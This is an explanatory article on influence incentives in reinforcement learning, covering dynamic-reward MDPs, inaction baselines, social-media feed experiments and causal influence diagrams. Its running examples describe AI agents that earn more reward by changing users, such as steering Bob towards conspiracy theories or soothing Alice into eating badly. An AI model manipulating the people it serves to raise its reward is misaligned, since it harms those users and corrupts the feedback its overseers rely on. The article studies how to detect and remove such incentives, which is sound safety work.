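# Influence incentives in reinforcement learning: formal definitions and when reward functions lead agents to change their users

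## A decision process in which the person can change

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Often the reward comes from a person. A recommender system is rewarded when a user clicks, and a chatbot may be rewarded when a rater prefers its answer. The standard theory treats that person's standards as fixed, but people change, partly because of the agent's actions. The agent may therefore sometimes receive more reward from a changed person than it could have from the original one. An influence incentive is, roughly, a feature of a reward scheme that makes changing the person part of the behaviour that receives the most reward.

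People's wishes can change while they use an AI assistant. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after, participants reported whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The researchers assigned conversation topics at random. The share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics but changed little among those assigned non-personal topics (20.2% to 19.0%), so the conversations were part of the reason for the shift. These are stated wishes, not records of whom anyone later turned to, and the experiment did not test whether OpenAI's training rewarded the shift.

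*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented user, Alice. For the sake of her health, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which version of Alice the assistant should obey. In a second version of the example, the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She is truly satisfied, but the Alice who made the original request might have been horrified.

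Recent work on personal assistants allows for users who change, but mainly treats the change as something the assistant must track. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personalisation, alters its users' preferences through life events such as a change of career. It comes with 83,024 ratings from real people as a guide to how often such events change preferences and by how much. The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps a memory of what the user likes and revises it as the user's preferences drift. Neither captures the problem in the second story about Alice, where the assistant itself caused the drift. To capture it, a model has to include the agent's action among the causes of the person's next state of mind.

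### The ordinary model

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions made in sequence. It has four parts, ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move, a single number. "Markov" means that what happens next is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. Some versions have extra parts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), for instance, adds a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less, and a distribution over starting states.

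A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the rewards add up. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1.

The value is an expectation because both the world and the policy may involve chance.

The MDP in this definition has a single reward function R, which stays the same at every step. That is fine for scoring a board game, but it is a problem for Alice because one version of her would rate a fast food delivery badly and the other would rate the same delivery well. R can represent only one of those ratings.

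### Adding the person

Carroll and colleagues make room for both with the Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S and A are the states of the world and the agent's actions, as before.
- Θ (capital theta) is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A single cognitive state, θ, covers anything in the person that affects how they evaluate the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
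- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state together. This is where influence enters the model, since θ′ can depend on the action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ.

Each reward function in the family scores every possible move, including moves made while the person is in a different cognitive state. So the health-conscious Alice's reward function also scores the fast food that the later Alice will order.

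A policy can now depend on the person's cognitive state θ as well as the state of the world s. With a fixed horizon, it may also depend on how many steps remain, so the general form is π(s, θ, t). The model is simplified in two ways. It includes only reachable cognitive states, which are those that at least one policy has some chance of bringing about. It also assumes that the designer knows all the reward functions and how the person's cognitive state changes. Nobody knows these things about a real user, but the assumption strengthens the argument, because if a problem remains even when the designer knows every R_θ perfectly, better measurement of people will not be enough to solve it.

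### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The running example in Carroll and colleagues is a very small DR-MDP in which an AI system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. There is only one world state, so the notation omits it. Bob has two cognitive states, θ_natural and θ_influenced, and starts in θ_natural. The "influence" action puts him in θ_influenced at the next step, and doing nothing puts him in θ_natural, whatever state he was in before. All transitions are deterministic.

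The rewards are as follows, with the totals for two simple policies over a horizon of ten steps:

| Who does the scoring | "Do nothing", one step | "Influence", one step | Always "do nothing", ten steps | Always "influence", ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even when he has come to believe in them, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even when he has stopped believing. Each row therefore applies to all ten steps, regardless of which Bob lives through them.

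These numbers are meant to be the values a designer would get by asking Bob, in each cognitive state, to put a value on each possible move. A man with a low opinion of conspiracy theorists could well report that he would hate to be shown conspiracy material, and perhaps that he would hate it most if he had already become a conspiracy theorist. The values only have to be plausible answers from Bob, not accurate measures of his welfare.

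A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected total reward when every step is scored with R_θ. For natural Bob, the optimal policy is to do nothing at every step, and for influenced Bob, it is to influence at every step. Any mix of the two is suboptimal for both, because each step switched from inaction to influence lowers the total by 110 under natural Bob's reward function and raises it by 200 under influenced Bob's.

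Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal under every reachable θ. Bob's case is ambiguous, but natural Bob and influenced Bob could disagree without making it so. Suppose influenced Bob scored both actions at −100. He would still disagree with natural Bob about how good inaction is, but "always do nothing" would be the best policy for natural Bob and tied for best for influenced Bob, so the case would not be ambiguous. An ordinary MDP is the special case with only one θ, so no such disagreement can arise.

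The definition also doesn't require the two Bobs to measure on the same scale, and perhaps they don't. It compares policies only within each row of the table and never adds natural Bob's points to influenced Bob's, so multiplying one row by a thousand would leave the case just as ambiguous. The scales matter only if somebody proposes to settle the conflict by adding up scores from different selves.

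### Someone has to choose an objective

If the DR-MDP is ambiguous, "maximise the reward" does not fully specify the agent's goal. The designer must also choose an objective U(ξ), which scores a whole trajectory ξ, the complete record of world states, cognitive states and actions. A policy is optimal with respect to U if it has the highest expected U(ξ). The choice of U determines which cognitive state's reward function evaluates each step, and therefore which changes in the person count as successes. A bad choice can make it optimal for the agent to push the person towards whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy, possibly by deceit or manipulation.

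It is tempting to reply that in Bob's case the choice is obvious. Influenced Bob is the product of the system's own meddling, so his opinion should not count. Carroll and colleagues answer this with a second story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or it can do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana does not want nudges: she scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. Energised Diana is glad of them, including the ones that reach her when she is tired, and scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100. These are Bob's four numbers, and the transitions are the same too. Yet many people who side with natural Bob will feel some pull towards energised Diana. (Not everyone will. Perhaps Diana has every right to stay on the couch, and the trainer is being paternalistic.)

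If the right answer differs between the two cases, no general rule that looks only at the mathematical structure can be right in both, because the structure is the same. That description seems to leave out what matters, and a fuller model would record that Bob's change came from conspiracy theories and Diana's from exercise. For two toy examples, anyone can write a separate objective for each. But Carroll and colleagues reply that a system such as a social media feed faces countless choices of this kind, about hobbies, travel and political parties, and nobody can list in advance all the facts that make one change welcome and another not. This means that the learned reward numbers alone will not supply the right objective, though it doesn't prove that the objective is out of reach. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose regulating how people's preferences develop instead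 of simply satisfying them. They agree that alignment stays underdetermined until someone assumes which of the evolving preferences should count.

### Turning the DR-MDP back into an MDP

Once the designer has chosen an objective U(ξ), they no longer need the DR-MDP formalism. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any DR-MDP and any U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies.

The proof constructs an MDP from the DR-MDP. Each state in the new MDP is the whole history up to that point, so the state at step t is the list (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, sₜ, θₜ). Each transition appends the latest action, world state and cognitive state to the list. The reward is zero until the end of the episode, when the agent receives U(ξ). This reward can always be computed because the history contains everything U depends on. Every trajectory therefore has the same total reward in the new MDP as the value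 U gave it in the DR-MDP, so the same policies are optimal in both.

Including the history in the state makes the state space larger. Bob has two cognitive states, but over ten steps the agent can face 1,023 different histories at which it must act: one at the first step, two at the second, and so on up to 512 at the tenth. Some objectives don't need the full history. The real-time reward objective counts each step as the person judges it at that moment, so the state only needs to include s and the current θ.

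The theorem implies that ordinary reinforcement learning can, at least in principle, handle a changing reward, because the problem can always be written as one with a fixed reward on a larger state. It also implies that when a designer writes down a fixed reward for a person who changes, the training setup implicitly uses some U, whether or not anyone thought about which one.

### Why not just put θ in the state?

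An obvious objection is that the family of reward functions is unnecessary, because θ can be part of the state. If the state is the pair (s, θ), a single reward function can depend on both, and the problem is an ordinary MDP. Computer scientists call an MDP whose state divides into components like this a factored MDP.

In Bob's case, the single reward function needs one number for taking the "influence" action when Bob is in θ_influenced. The DR-MDP has two candidates, 100 from influenced Bob and −100 from natural Bob. A designer who makes the obvious choice of 100, because Bob is currently influenced, has adopted the real-time reward objective without giving a reason. It is also unclear which Bob counts as current the first time the agent takes the "influence" action, since he is natural before it and influenced after it. The reward is −100 if the earlier Bob evaluates the action and 100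 if the later one does. Convention favours the earlier Bob, though nothing in the factored MDP requires it.

Alternatively, the designer can leave the entry blank and say that the factored MDP does not specify how θ should enter the reward. That is fair, but it gives the factored MDP the same gap as the DR-MDP, with a poorer notation for describing it. A single reward function assigns one value to each situation, so it cannot represent both Bob's opinion of being a contented conspiracy theorist while he is one and his opinion of it beforehand. The earlier opinion is often the one that matters when the concern is manipulation.

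The objection is right that the reward parameter of a DR-MDP can be treated as part of the system's state, and Kanwal and Tran describe it that way themselves. But this doesn't settle whose evaluation counts.

### What θ stands for

So far θ has been whatever suited the example. In a real system the reward function usually comes from feedback, and Carroll and colleagues base their definition on that. A person's reward function under θ is whatever the best available reward-learning method would return if someone applied it now to find out how that person would currently evaluate each possible move. The same method may return a different function for the same person at another time, and over eighty years it almost certainly would.

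The term is "cognitive states" rather than "preferences" because learning methods pick up more than preferences. A method may infer from clicks that people like clickbait, or from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose. These inferences most commonly assume Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person chooses an option rises exponentially with its reward, so mistakes are just random noise around what the person wants. Real mistakes are not just random noise, and whatever the assumption gets wrong ends up in the learned reward function.

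Designers seem unlikely to recover the person's true reward function, which might not change at all, because either the learning method would have to remove every bias or the person would have to give unbiased feedback. Earlier theoretical results, which Carroll and colleagues cite, rule out learning human biases in general, and no fully informed, perfectly calm judge is available to give the feedback instead. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a single true function exists. In practice, then, designers work with learned functions that change or appear to change.

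Belief change is the most awkward case. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want because they believe it will get them there. Someone who asks an assistant to order a supplement and later learns that it does nothing will score the next order differently, though they care about their health as much as before. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call this a change of reward function. They take much the same view of satiation, since someone who turns down breakfast just after eating it has not acquired new tastes. But the DR-MDP does not enforce the distinction between these changes and changes in preferences, so whatever the learning method fails to separate from preferences stays in θ.

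Satiation can be hard to distinguish from a change in preferences. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 people and chatbots with adjustable warmth. In the first session, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the distant ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warm versions and partly because they had come to like the distant ones more. Over the same weeks, users became sadder about parting from the chatbot. This sadness increased more steeply for the warm versions, whose users also finished with stronger intentions to seek AI companionship. The fading appeal looks like satiation, while the stronger intentions look like a change in what people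 want. Because both happened to the same people in the same month, a method that learns from their feedback would have trouble telling them apart.

One response is to model beliefs separately. Kanwal and Tran's framework does this with a belief state b alongside the preference state θ. This makes the description cleaner, but the designer must still choose an objective under which the agent gains nothing by making the person's beliefs worse. One option is to score every step as the person would score it if their beliefs were correct.

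In Bob's case, becoming a conspiracy theorist seems to be at least as much a change of belief as a change of taste. If the designer moved Bob's beliefs out of θ and scored everything using accurate beliefs, the conflict between the two Bobs might shrink or disappear. But someone would have to decide which of Bob's beliefs are accurate, and influenced Bob would not accept the designer's answer.

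## Measuring influence against an inactive agent

A person's cognitive state can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. People grow up, get bored and talk to their friends. To separate the agent's effect from everything else, Carroll and colleagues compare how the person develops under the agent's policy with how they would have developed without the agent. They represent "without the agent" by an inaction policy, π_noop, which takes a "do nothing" action at every step. ("Noop" is programmers' shorthand for "no operation".)

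### The definitions

Let ξ^θ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}) be the sequence of cognitive states a person goes through. Chance may play a part, so each policy π gives every possible sequence a probability, P(ξ^θ | π). Three definitions follow:

- The natural reward evolution is P(ξ^θ | π_noop), the probability of each sequence if the agent does nothing throughout.
- A policy π influences the reward if P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop). "Reward" here means the person's reward function, not the amount the agent receives.
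- An objective U(ξ) creates an influence incentive if P(ξ^θ | π*) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop) for every policy π* that is optimal with respect to U. In other words, the agent cannot get the highest expected score while leaving the person's development as it would have been.

In the conspiracy example, if the agent does nothing for ten steps, Bob stays in θ_natural at every step with probability 1. Under the policy that always influences, he is in θ_natural at the first step and θ_influenced at the other nine. The sequences differ, so this policy influences him.

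Whether an influence incentive exists depends on the objective. If natural Bob scores every step, doing nothing is the only optimal policy, so there is no incentive. Under the real-time reward objective, Bob scores each step using the reward function he has at that step. Always influencing him then earns −100 once and 100 nine times, a total of 800, while doing nothing earns 100. No mixture of the two actions earns more than 800, so every optimal policy influences Bob and the incentive exists.

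The definition compares Bob's path with the one he would follow if the agent did nothing, not with his starting point. Suppose he starts in θ_influenced. If the agent does nothing, he returns to θ_natural one step later. An agent that keeps him in θ_influenced by showing him conspiracy theories still influences him, even though his state doesn't change, because it prevents that return.

### Influence towards a state, and people the agent cannot influence

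Carroll and colleagues also give what they call a rough definition of influence "towards" a particular cognitive state θ. An objective creates an incentive for such influence if θ is the most likely cognitive state at the final time T under every optimal policy, but not under the inaction policy. Real-time reward creates an incentive to influence Bob towards θ_influenced, because he is certain to end in that state under every optimal policy and certain not to under inaction.

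The definition is less satisfactory when outcomes are uncertain. For example, users might each have a 10% chance of becoming conspiracy theorists without the agent and a 45% chance under its only optimal policy. The agent would have an influence incentive, but not one that counts as influence towards conspiracy theories, because each user would still be more likely not to become a conspiracy theorist. Yet among a million such users, the agent would create about 350,000 extra conspiracy theorists. An increase from 49% to 51% would count, because it would change the most likely outcome.

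At the other extreme, a person is uninfluenceable if P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop) for every policy π. Bob doesn't meet this condition because one action is enough to change him. If a coin toss that the agent couldn't affect decided his state at each step, he would be uninfluenceable, even though he could still change. No objective could then create an influence incentive, but his two selves would still disagree about what the agent should show him, and the designer would still have to choose between them.

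### The missing last state

As printed, the sequence ξ^θ ends one step too early. It stops at θ_{H−1}, the person's state when the agent takes its last action, and leaves out θ_H, the only state that action can affect. In a one-step problem the sequence is just θ₀, which is the same under every policy, so every person counts as uninfluenceable.

This conflicts with Carroll and colleagues' point elsewhere that manipulating Bob is optimal, even with a horizon of 1, if Bob as he is at the end scores the outcome. The "influence" action produces influenced Bob, who gives it 100, while doing nothing leaves natural Bob, who gives inaction 10. The agent has no influence incentive here under the printed definition, although it does under their definition of influence towards a state if T means the end of the episode. Leaving θ_H out of ξ^θ is probably a slip, since their full trajectories ξ include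 it. Letting ξ^θ run from θ₀ to θ_H fixes the problem.

### What the definition counts

An incentive exists only if every optimal policy influences the person, so a tie with a policy that leaves them alone removes it. In a three-step version of Bob's case with real-time reward, suppose influenced Bob's score for the "influence" action is 65 instead of 100. Always influencing then earns −100 + 65 + 65 = 30, and doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Doing nothing is also optimal, so there is no incentive. If the score is 66, always influencing earns 32 and the incentive exists.

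At a score of 65, training could produce either policy, so the absence of an influence incentive means only that the agent *can* get the maximum without influencing anyone. Even without the incentive, imperfect training might well produce a policy that influences people and earns slightly less than the maximum. At a score of 64, for example, influencing earns 28 out of a possible 30.

The definition also applies whether or not the influence is welcome. The example of Diana, the tired user with the AI personal trainer, uses the same numbers as Bob's, so real-time reward creates the same incentive to nudge her off the couch. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. An influence incentive is therefore not a fault in itself, but someone has to judge the influence it leads to.

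Influence incentives also include cases where changing the user is only a side effect. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. With Bob, this agent would choose between its two actions with equal probability at each step, leaving him a 1 in 1,024 chance of remaining natural throughout ten steps. The optimal policy changes Bob even though his state doesn't affect the agent's reward. Narrower definitions, such as the instrumental control incentive, exclude such cases.

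The definition uses "≠", so any difference in the probabilities counts, however small. This is perhaps its most awkward feature. A weather app that tells someone it will rain changes that person's beliefs, which are part of θ. Unless the designer divides cognitive states very coarsely, almost any useful system will have an influence incentive, and the definition will not distinguish the weather app from a propaganda channel.

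Kanwal and Tran instead measure the size of the difference. For a policy π and a baseline policy π₀, they define the divergence at step t as

Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where E_π[θₜ] is the person's expected preference state under π, and d is some measure of distance. They propose a limit on Δ at each step and a budget for its sum over time. If natural Bob is 0 and influenced Bob is 1, influencing him at all ten steps uses up 10 units of the budget, while influencing him once and then leaving him alone uses 1.

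This definition gives degrees of influence, but it compares only expected states. Suppose a feed turns a political moderate into a left-wing or a right-wing extremist, with equal probability. The expected state may still be moderate, in which case the divergence is zero. The definition of Carroll and colleagues would detect this influence because it compares the full distributions. Kanwal and Tran also leave the distance measure and the limits open, so a designer still has to decide how much influence to allow.

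### What "do nothing" means

All of these definitions need a baseline. A cleaning robot can stand still, but a news feed has to show something, in some order. For a chatbot, doing nothing could mean silence, a refusal, a stock reply or the answer an older model would have given. A silent system also differs from an absent one, since someone whose chatbot does not answer a question about chest pain may be worse off than someone who never had a chatbot and called a doctor.

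Carroll and colleagues run into this in one of their own examples, where a recommender can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more immediate reward but leaves the user disillusioned. They treat news as the default because a feed based on upvotes would probably serve it, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The table gives the verdicts for a single recommendation under three possible defaults, with the user's state afterwards included in the sequence.

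| Default | User's state after the default | Does showing clickbait influence the user? | Does showing news influence the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Normal | Yes | No |
| Clickbait | Disillusioned | No | Yes |
| A coin toss between them | Normal or disillusioned, 50% each | Yes | Yes |

An agent that maximises immediate reward will show clickbait in all three cases. The agent, the user and the rewards are the same each time, but the agent has an influence incentive if the default is news or the coin toss, and none if the default is clickbait.

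Researchers who study social media have the same trouble with "algorithmic amplification", the extra reach that a ranking algorithm gives to some content. A common baseline is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) argues that such a feed is not neutral, because it favours accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. A chronological list of every new item would be useless on YouTube or Spotify. The paper mentions a textbook algorithm and the platform's previous algorithm as alternatives, but considers neither naturally impartial. Other researchers have used random recommendations, or no platform at all, as the baseline.

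The right baseline may also depend on what the system is for. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor. If an AI tutor leaves a pupil keener on mathematics than an inactive one would, but less keen than a human tutor would, it has increased the pupil's interest by the first baseline and reduced it by the second. A no-intervention baseline treats reward evolution as "natural" only in the sense that the agent did not cause it, and they warn that this baseline is inadequate when a person's existing course involves something like addiction.

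Work on side effects, where designers penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, uses similar comparisons. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes an inaction baseline, in which the agent has done nothing since the start, from a stepwise baseline, in which it omits only its latest action. Carroll and colleagues' definitions use the inaction baseline. If a feed permanently changes a user on the first day and then does nothing, the inaction baseline shows a difference on every later day, while the stepwise baseline shows one only on the first.

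Inaction can also be dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. A baseline has to be safe if the designer penalises the agent for departing from it, but not if it is only used to measure influence.

### Twitter's control group

Twitter (now X) attempted such a baseline. When it began to personalise its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1% of users on the reverse-chronological feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the personalised timeline.

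"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" compared how far legislators' tweets reached among users with a personalised timeline and a control group with a chronological one. It covered 3,634 accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 0% means that a party's tweets reached the same share of users in both groups, and 100% means that the personalised timeline doubled their reach. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. The largest mainstream party of the right had significantly more amplification than its counterpart on the left in every country except Germany.

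These figures measure exposure, not preferences. A user "encountered" a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Huszár and colleagues compared what the two feeds showed people, which the DR-MDP represents as actions and world states. They did not measure θ, so the results cannot establish that the ranking influenced anyone in the sense defined above.

The algorithm also affected the control group indirectly, because its members still saw posts shared by people whose own timelines were personalised. Huszár and colleagues expect this to have narrowed the gap between the groups, so their figures probably understate the effect. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm under study kept changing, partly because of the experiment.

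Later work with the same kind of baseline comes closer to measuring θ. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, users reported how tweets made them feel. Tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking made them feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents than tweets from a chronological feed did. Such feelings are part of θ, though they may not last.

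Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, measured attitudes after a longer period. In 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed produced no comparable shift back.

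Part of the explanation seems to be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. (The users had chosen their original settings, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.) A chronological feed can therefore reflect the effects of earlier ranking. The DR-MDP can represent this by including the list of followed accounts in the starting state s₀, but the "natural" evolution then depends on which moment the researcher chooses as the start. The lack of an effect in one direction also doesn't show that these users were uninfluenceable.

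Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the inaction policy is hard to pin down in practice, and cite the Twitter study as one attempt to approximate it. They reply that the baseline is still useful for theoretical analysis, and that designers should be more cautious about influence where a baseline is especially hard to specify. The first point seems right, because once a toy problem has a stated default, the definitions give definite results and one can compare objectives under that default. The advice to be cautious is also sensible, but it doesn't provide a way to measure influence. Anyone who claims that a deployed feed influences its users still has to specify the alternative feed and the date from which the comparison runs.

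## Direct and indirect incentives

The broad definition of an influence incentive does not depend on why the best policies change a person. An agent that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist because he then gives it higher scores meets the definition, and so does an agent that does so by accident while doing something unrelated. A designer would probably want to treat these cases differently. Breaking the link between Bob's state of mind and the agent's reward may help in the first case, but the second case has no such link.

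Distinguishing the two cases requires a causal model, because the probabilities of Bob's possible futures show only that he changes.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent what the agent maximises, and structure nodes represent everything else. No arrows lead out of a utility node. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is called an information link and means the agent can observe that variable before it chooses.

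*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects the students' test results both directly and through its effect on attendance. The test results are the lecturer's utility. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision does not affect illness.

The diagram records which variables affect which, but not how or by how much. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds this information. It has four parts, ⟨G, E, F, P⟩:

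- G is the causal influence diagram.
- E is a set of exogenous variables, one for each node, which supply all the randomness in the model.
- F is a set of functions. Each one gives the value of a node from the values of its direct causes and its own exogenous variable.
- P is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another.

F contains no functions for decision nodes, because the agent's policy supplies them. Once the policy is fixed, the exogenous variables determine everything else. "What if" questions then have definite answers, which come from keeping the exogenous variables at the same values, changing one node, and recomputing everything that depends on it. Y_x is the value Y would have if X were set to x.

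These expressions can be nested. In the lecture example, T is the test result, A is attendance, and l means that the lecture is online. A_l is the attendance if the lecture were online. T_{A_l} is the test result if the lecture stayed in the classroom but attendance were what it would have been online. No lecturer could arrange this, but its value can still be calculated from the model, and it isolates the part of the decision's effect caused by the change in attendance.

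### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a nested counterfactual of this kind to define an instrumental control incentive (ICI). The agent makes a single decision D after observing its context, pa_D. It has an ICI on a variable X in that context if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d gives

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa_D].

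The right-hand side is the agent's ordinary expected utility. The left-hand side is its expected utility when X takes the value it would have had under d, while everything else still responds to the decision the agent actually makes. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and another that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change the agent's utility, there is an ICI on X.

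Bob's case shows how the calculation works. Suppose there is a single step, and Bob scores it as he is at the end. The best action is "influence", which earns 100 from influenced Bob. Let X be Bob's final state and d be "do nothing". The agent still takes the "influence" action, but Bob ends up in the natural state he would have reached after inaction. Natural Bob gives the action −100. Since the rewards differ, the agent has an ICI on Bob's final state. This is a direct influence incentive, because changing Bob is part of how the agent obtains the reward.

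If Bob's initial state determines how the step is scored, the best action is to do nothing, which earns 10. The reward no longer depends on his final state, so replacing that state with θ_influenced still gives 10, and there is no ICI.

This definition compares the agent's decision with other decisions the agent could have made, so unlike the broad definition, it needs no inaction policy. For example, it doesn't matter whether a news feed's default is news or clickbait. However, it requires a causal model detailed enough to separate an action's effect through X from its other effects.

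The definition also uses "≠", so it covers alternative values of X that would lower the agent's utility as well as those that would raise it. An agent can therefore have an ICI on something it already keeps in the best possible condition.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used an earlier, looser definition, under which an agent has an incentive to control a variable if being able to set it to any value would give the agent more utility. Carey and colleagues objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it had no way to influence that. The ICI avoids this problem by considering only the values X would take under decisions available to the agent.

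### What the graph can rule out

Calculating an ICI requires all the functions and probabilities in the SCIM, which designers rarely know. The main appeal of *Agent Incentives* is a test that uses only the graph. A CID with one decision admits an ICI on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through X, to a utility node.

In the lecture example, attendance lies on such a path. Illness affects the test results, but no path leads from the decision to illness, so the lecturer cannot have an ICI on it.

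If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value under every decision, and replacing X with X_d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to utility, then X_d may differ from X, but the difference does not affect utility. Either way, the two sides of the definition are equal for any functions and any probabilities, so a missing path rules out the ICI in every SCIM with that graph.

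The presence of a path shows only that the incentive can occur in some model with that graph. Carey (2024) proves this in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* by constructing a suitable SCIM. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the value of the node before it, and every other node is 0. The optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the later nodes on the path would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0. The incentive need not occur in every model with the same graph. For example, if natural Bob and influenced Bob gave every action the same score, the agent would have no ICI on Bob's state, even though the diagram could still have an arrow from his state to the reward.

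According to Carey, it is an open question how often an incentive that the graph allows is actually present, and the graph doesn't show how strong the incentive is. The test can therefore show that a reward scheme creates no direct influence incentives, but a path is only a reason to check the numbers to see whether an incentive exists and how strong it is.

A finding of no incentive also depends on the graph being correct. If a designer leaves out the arrow from a user's mood to the user's clicks, the test may rule out an incentive that exists. Omitting an arrow is more dangerous than adding an unnecessary one, which can at worst cause a false alarm.

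### When the agent acts more than once

The definition covers one decision, but a recommender or a chatbot makes many. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) handles this by evaluating one action at a time and assuming that all later actions follow the policy the agent currently expects to use. The later decisions then behave like ordinary nodes, leaving only one decision.

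Whether an agent has an ICI can depend on the policy assumed for the other decisions. Carey gives the example of a lock with the combination 9-9, where the agent sets one digit and then the other. If the agent has set the first digit to 9, it has an ICI on the second, because setting that to 9 opens the lock. If it has set the first digit to 8, the lock will stay shut whatever the agent does next, so it has no ICI on the second digit.

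Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of a multi-decision incentive. They differ in whether the incentive must be present under all policies or just one, and in whether only optimal policies count. One graphical test can rule out all four. The designer turns every decision except the one of interest into an ordinary node and looks for a path. If there isn't one, no choice of policy for the other decisions can create the incentive.

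Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to treat the whole policy as one large decision. This works only when there is a single agent, and it doesn't show which decision the incentive belongs to. Assuming a fixed later policy also has a weakness, because real policies adapt. For example, an agent that gained more control over a user's opinions would probably also change its later plans.

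### Three routes through the person

For the agent to have an ICI on a person's cognitive state θ, a path must run from its action, through θ, to its utility. There are three ways this can happen:

- The scoring route: action → θ → utility. The changed person scores the agent differently.
- The behaviour route: action → θ → the person's behaviour → utility. The changed person does something different, and the reward depends on it.
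- The later-action route: action → θ → the agent's later action → utility. The agent observes the changed person and acts differently itself.

The one-step version of Bob's case is an example of the scoring route, which exists whenever the reward depends on a θ that the agent can affect. A designer can remove this route by scoring every step with a reward function that the agent cannot change.

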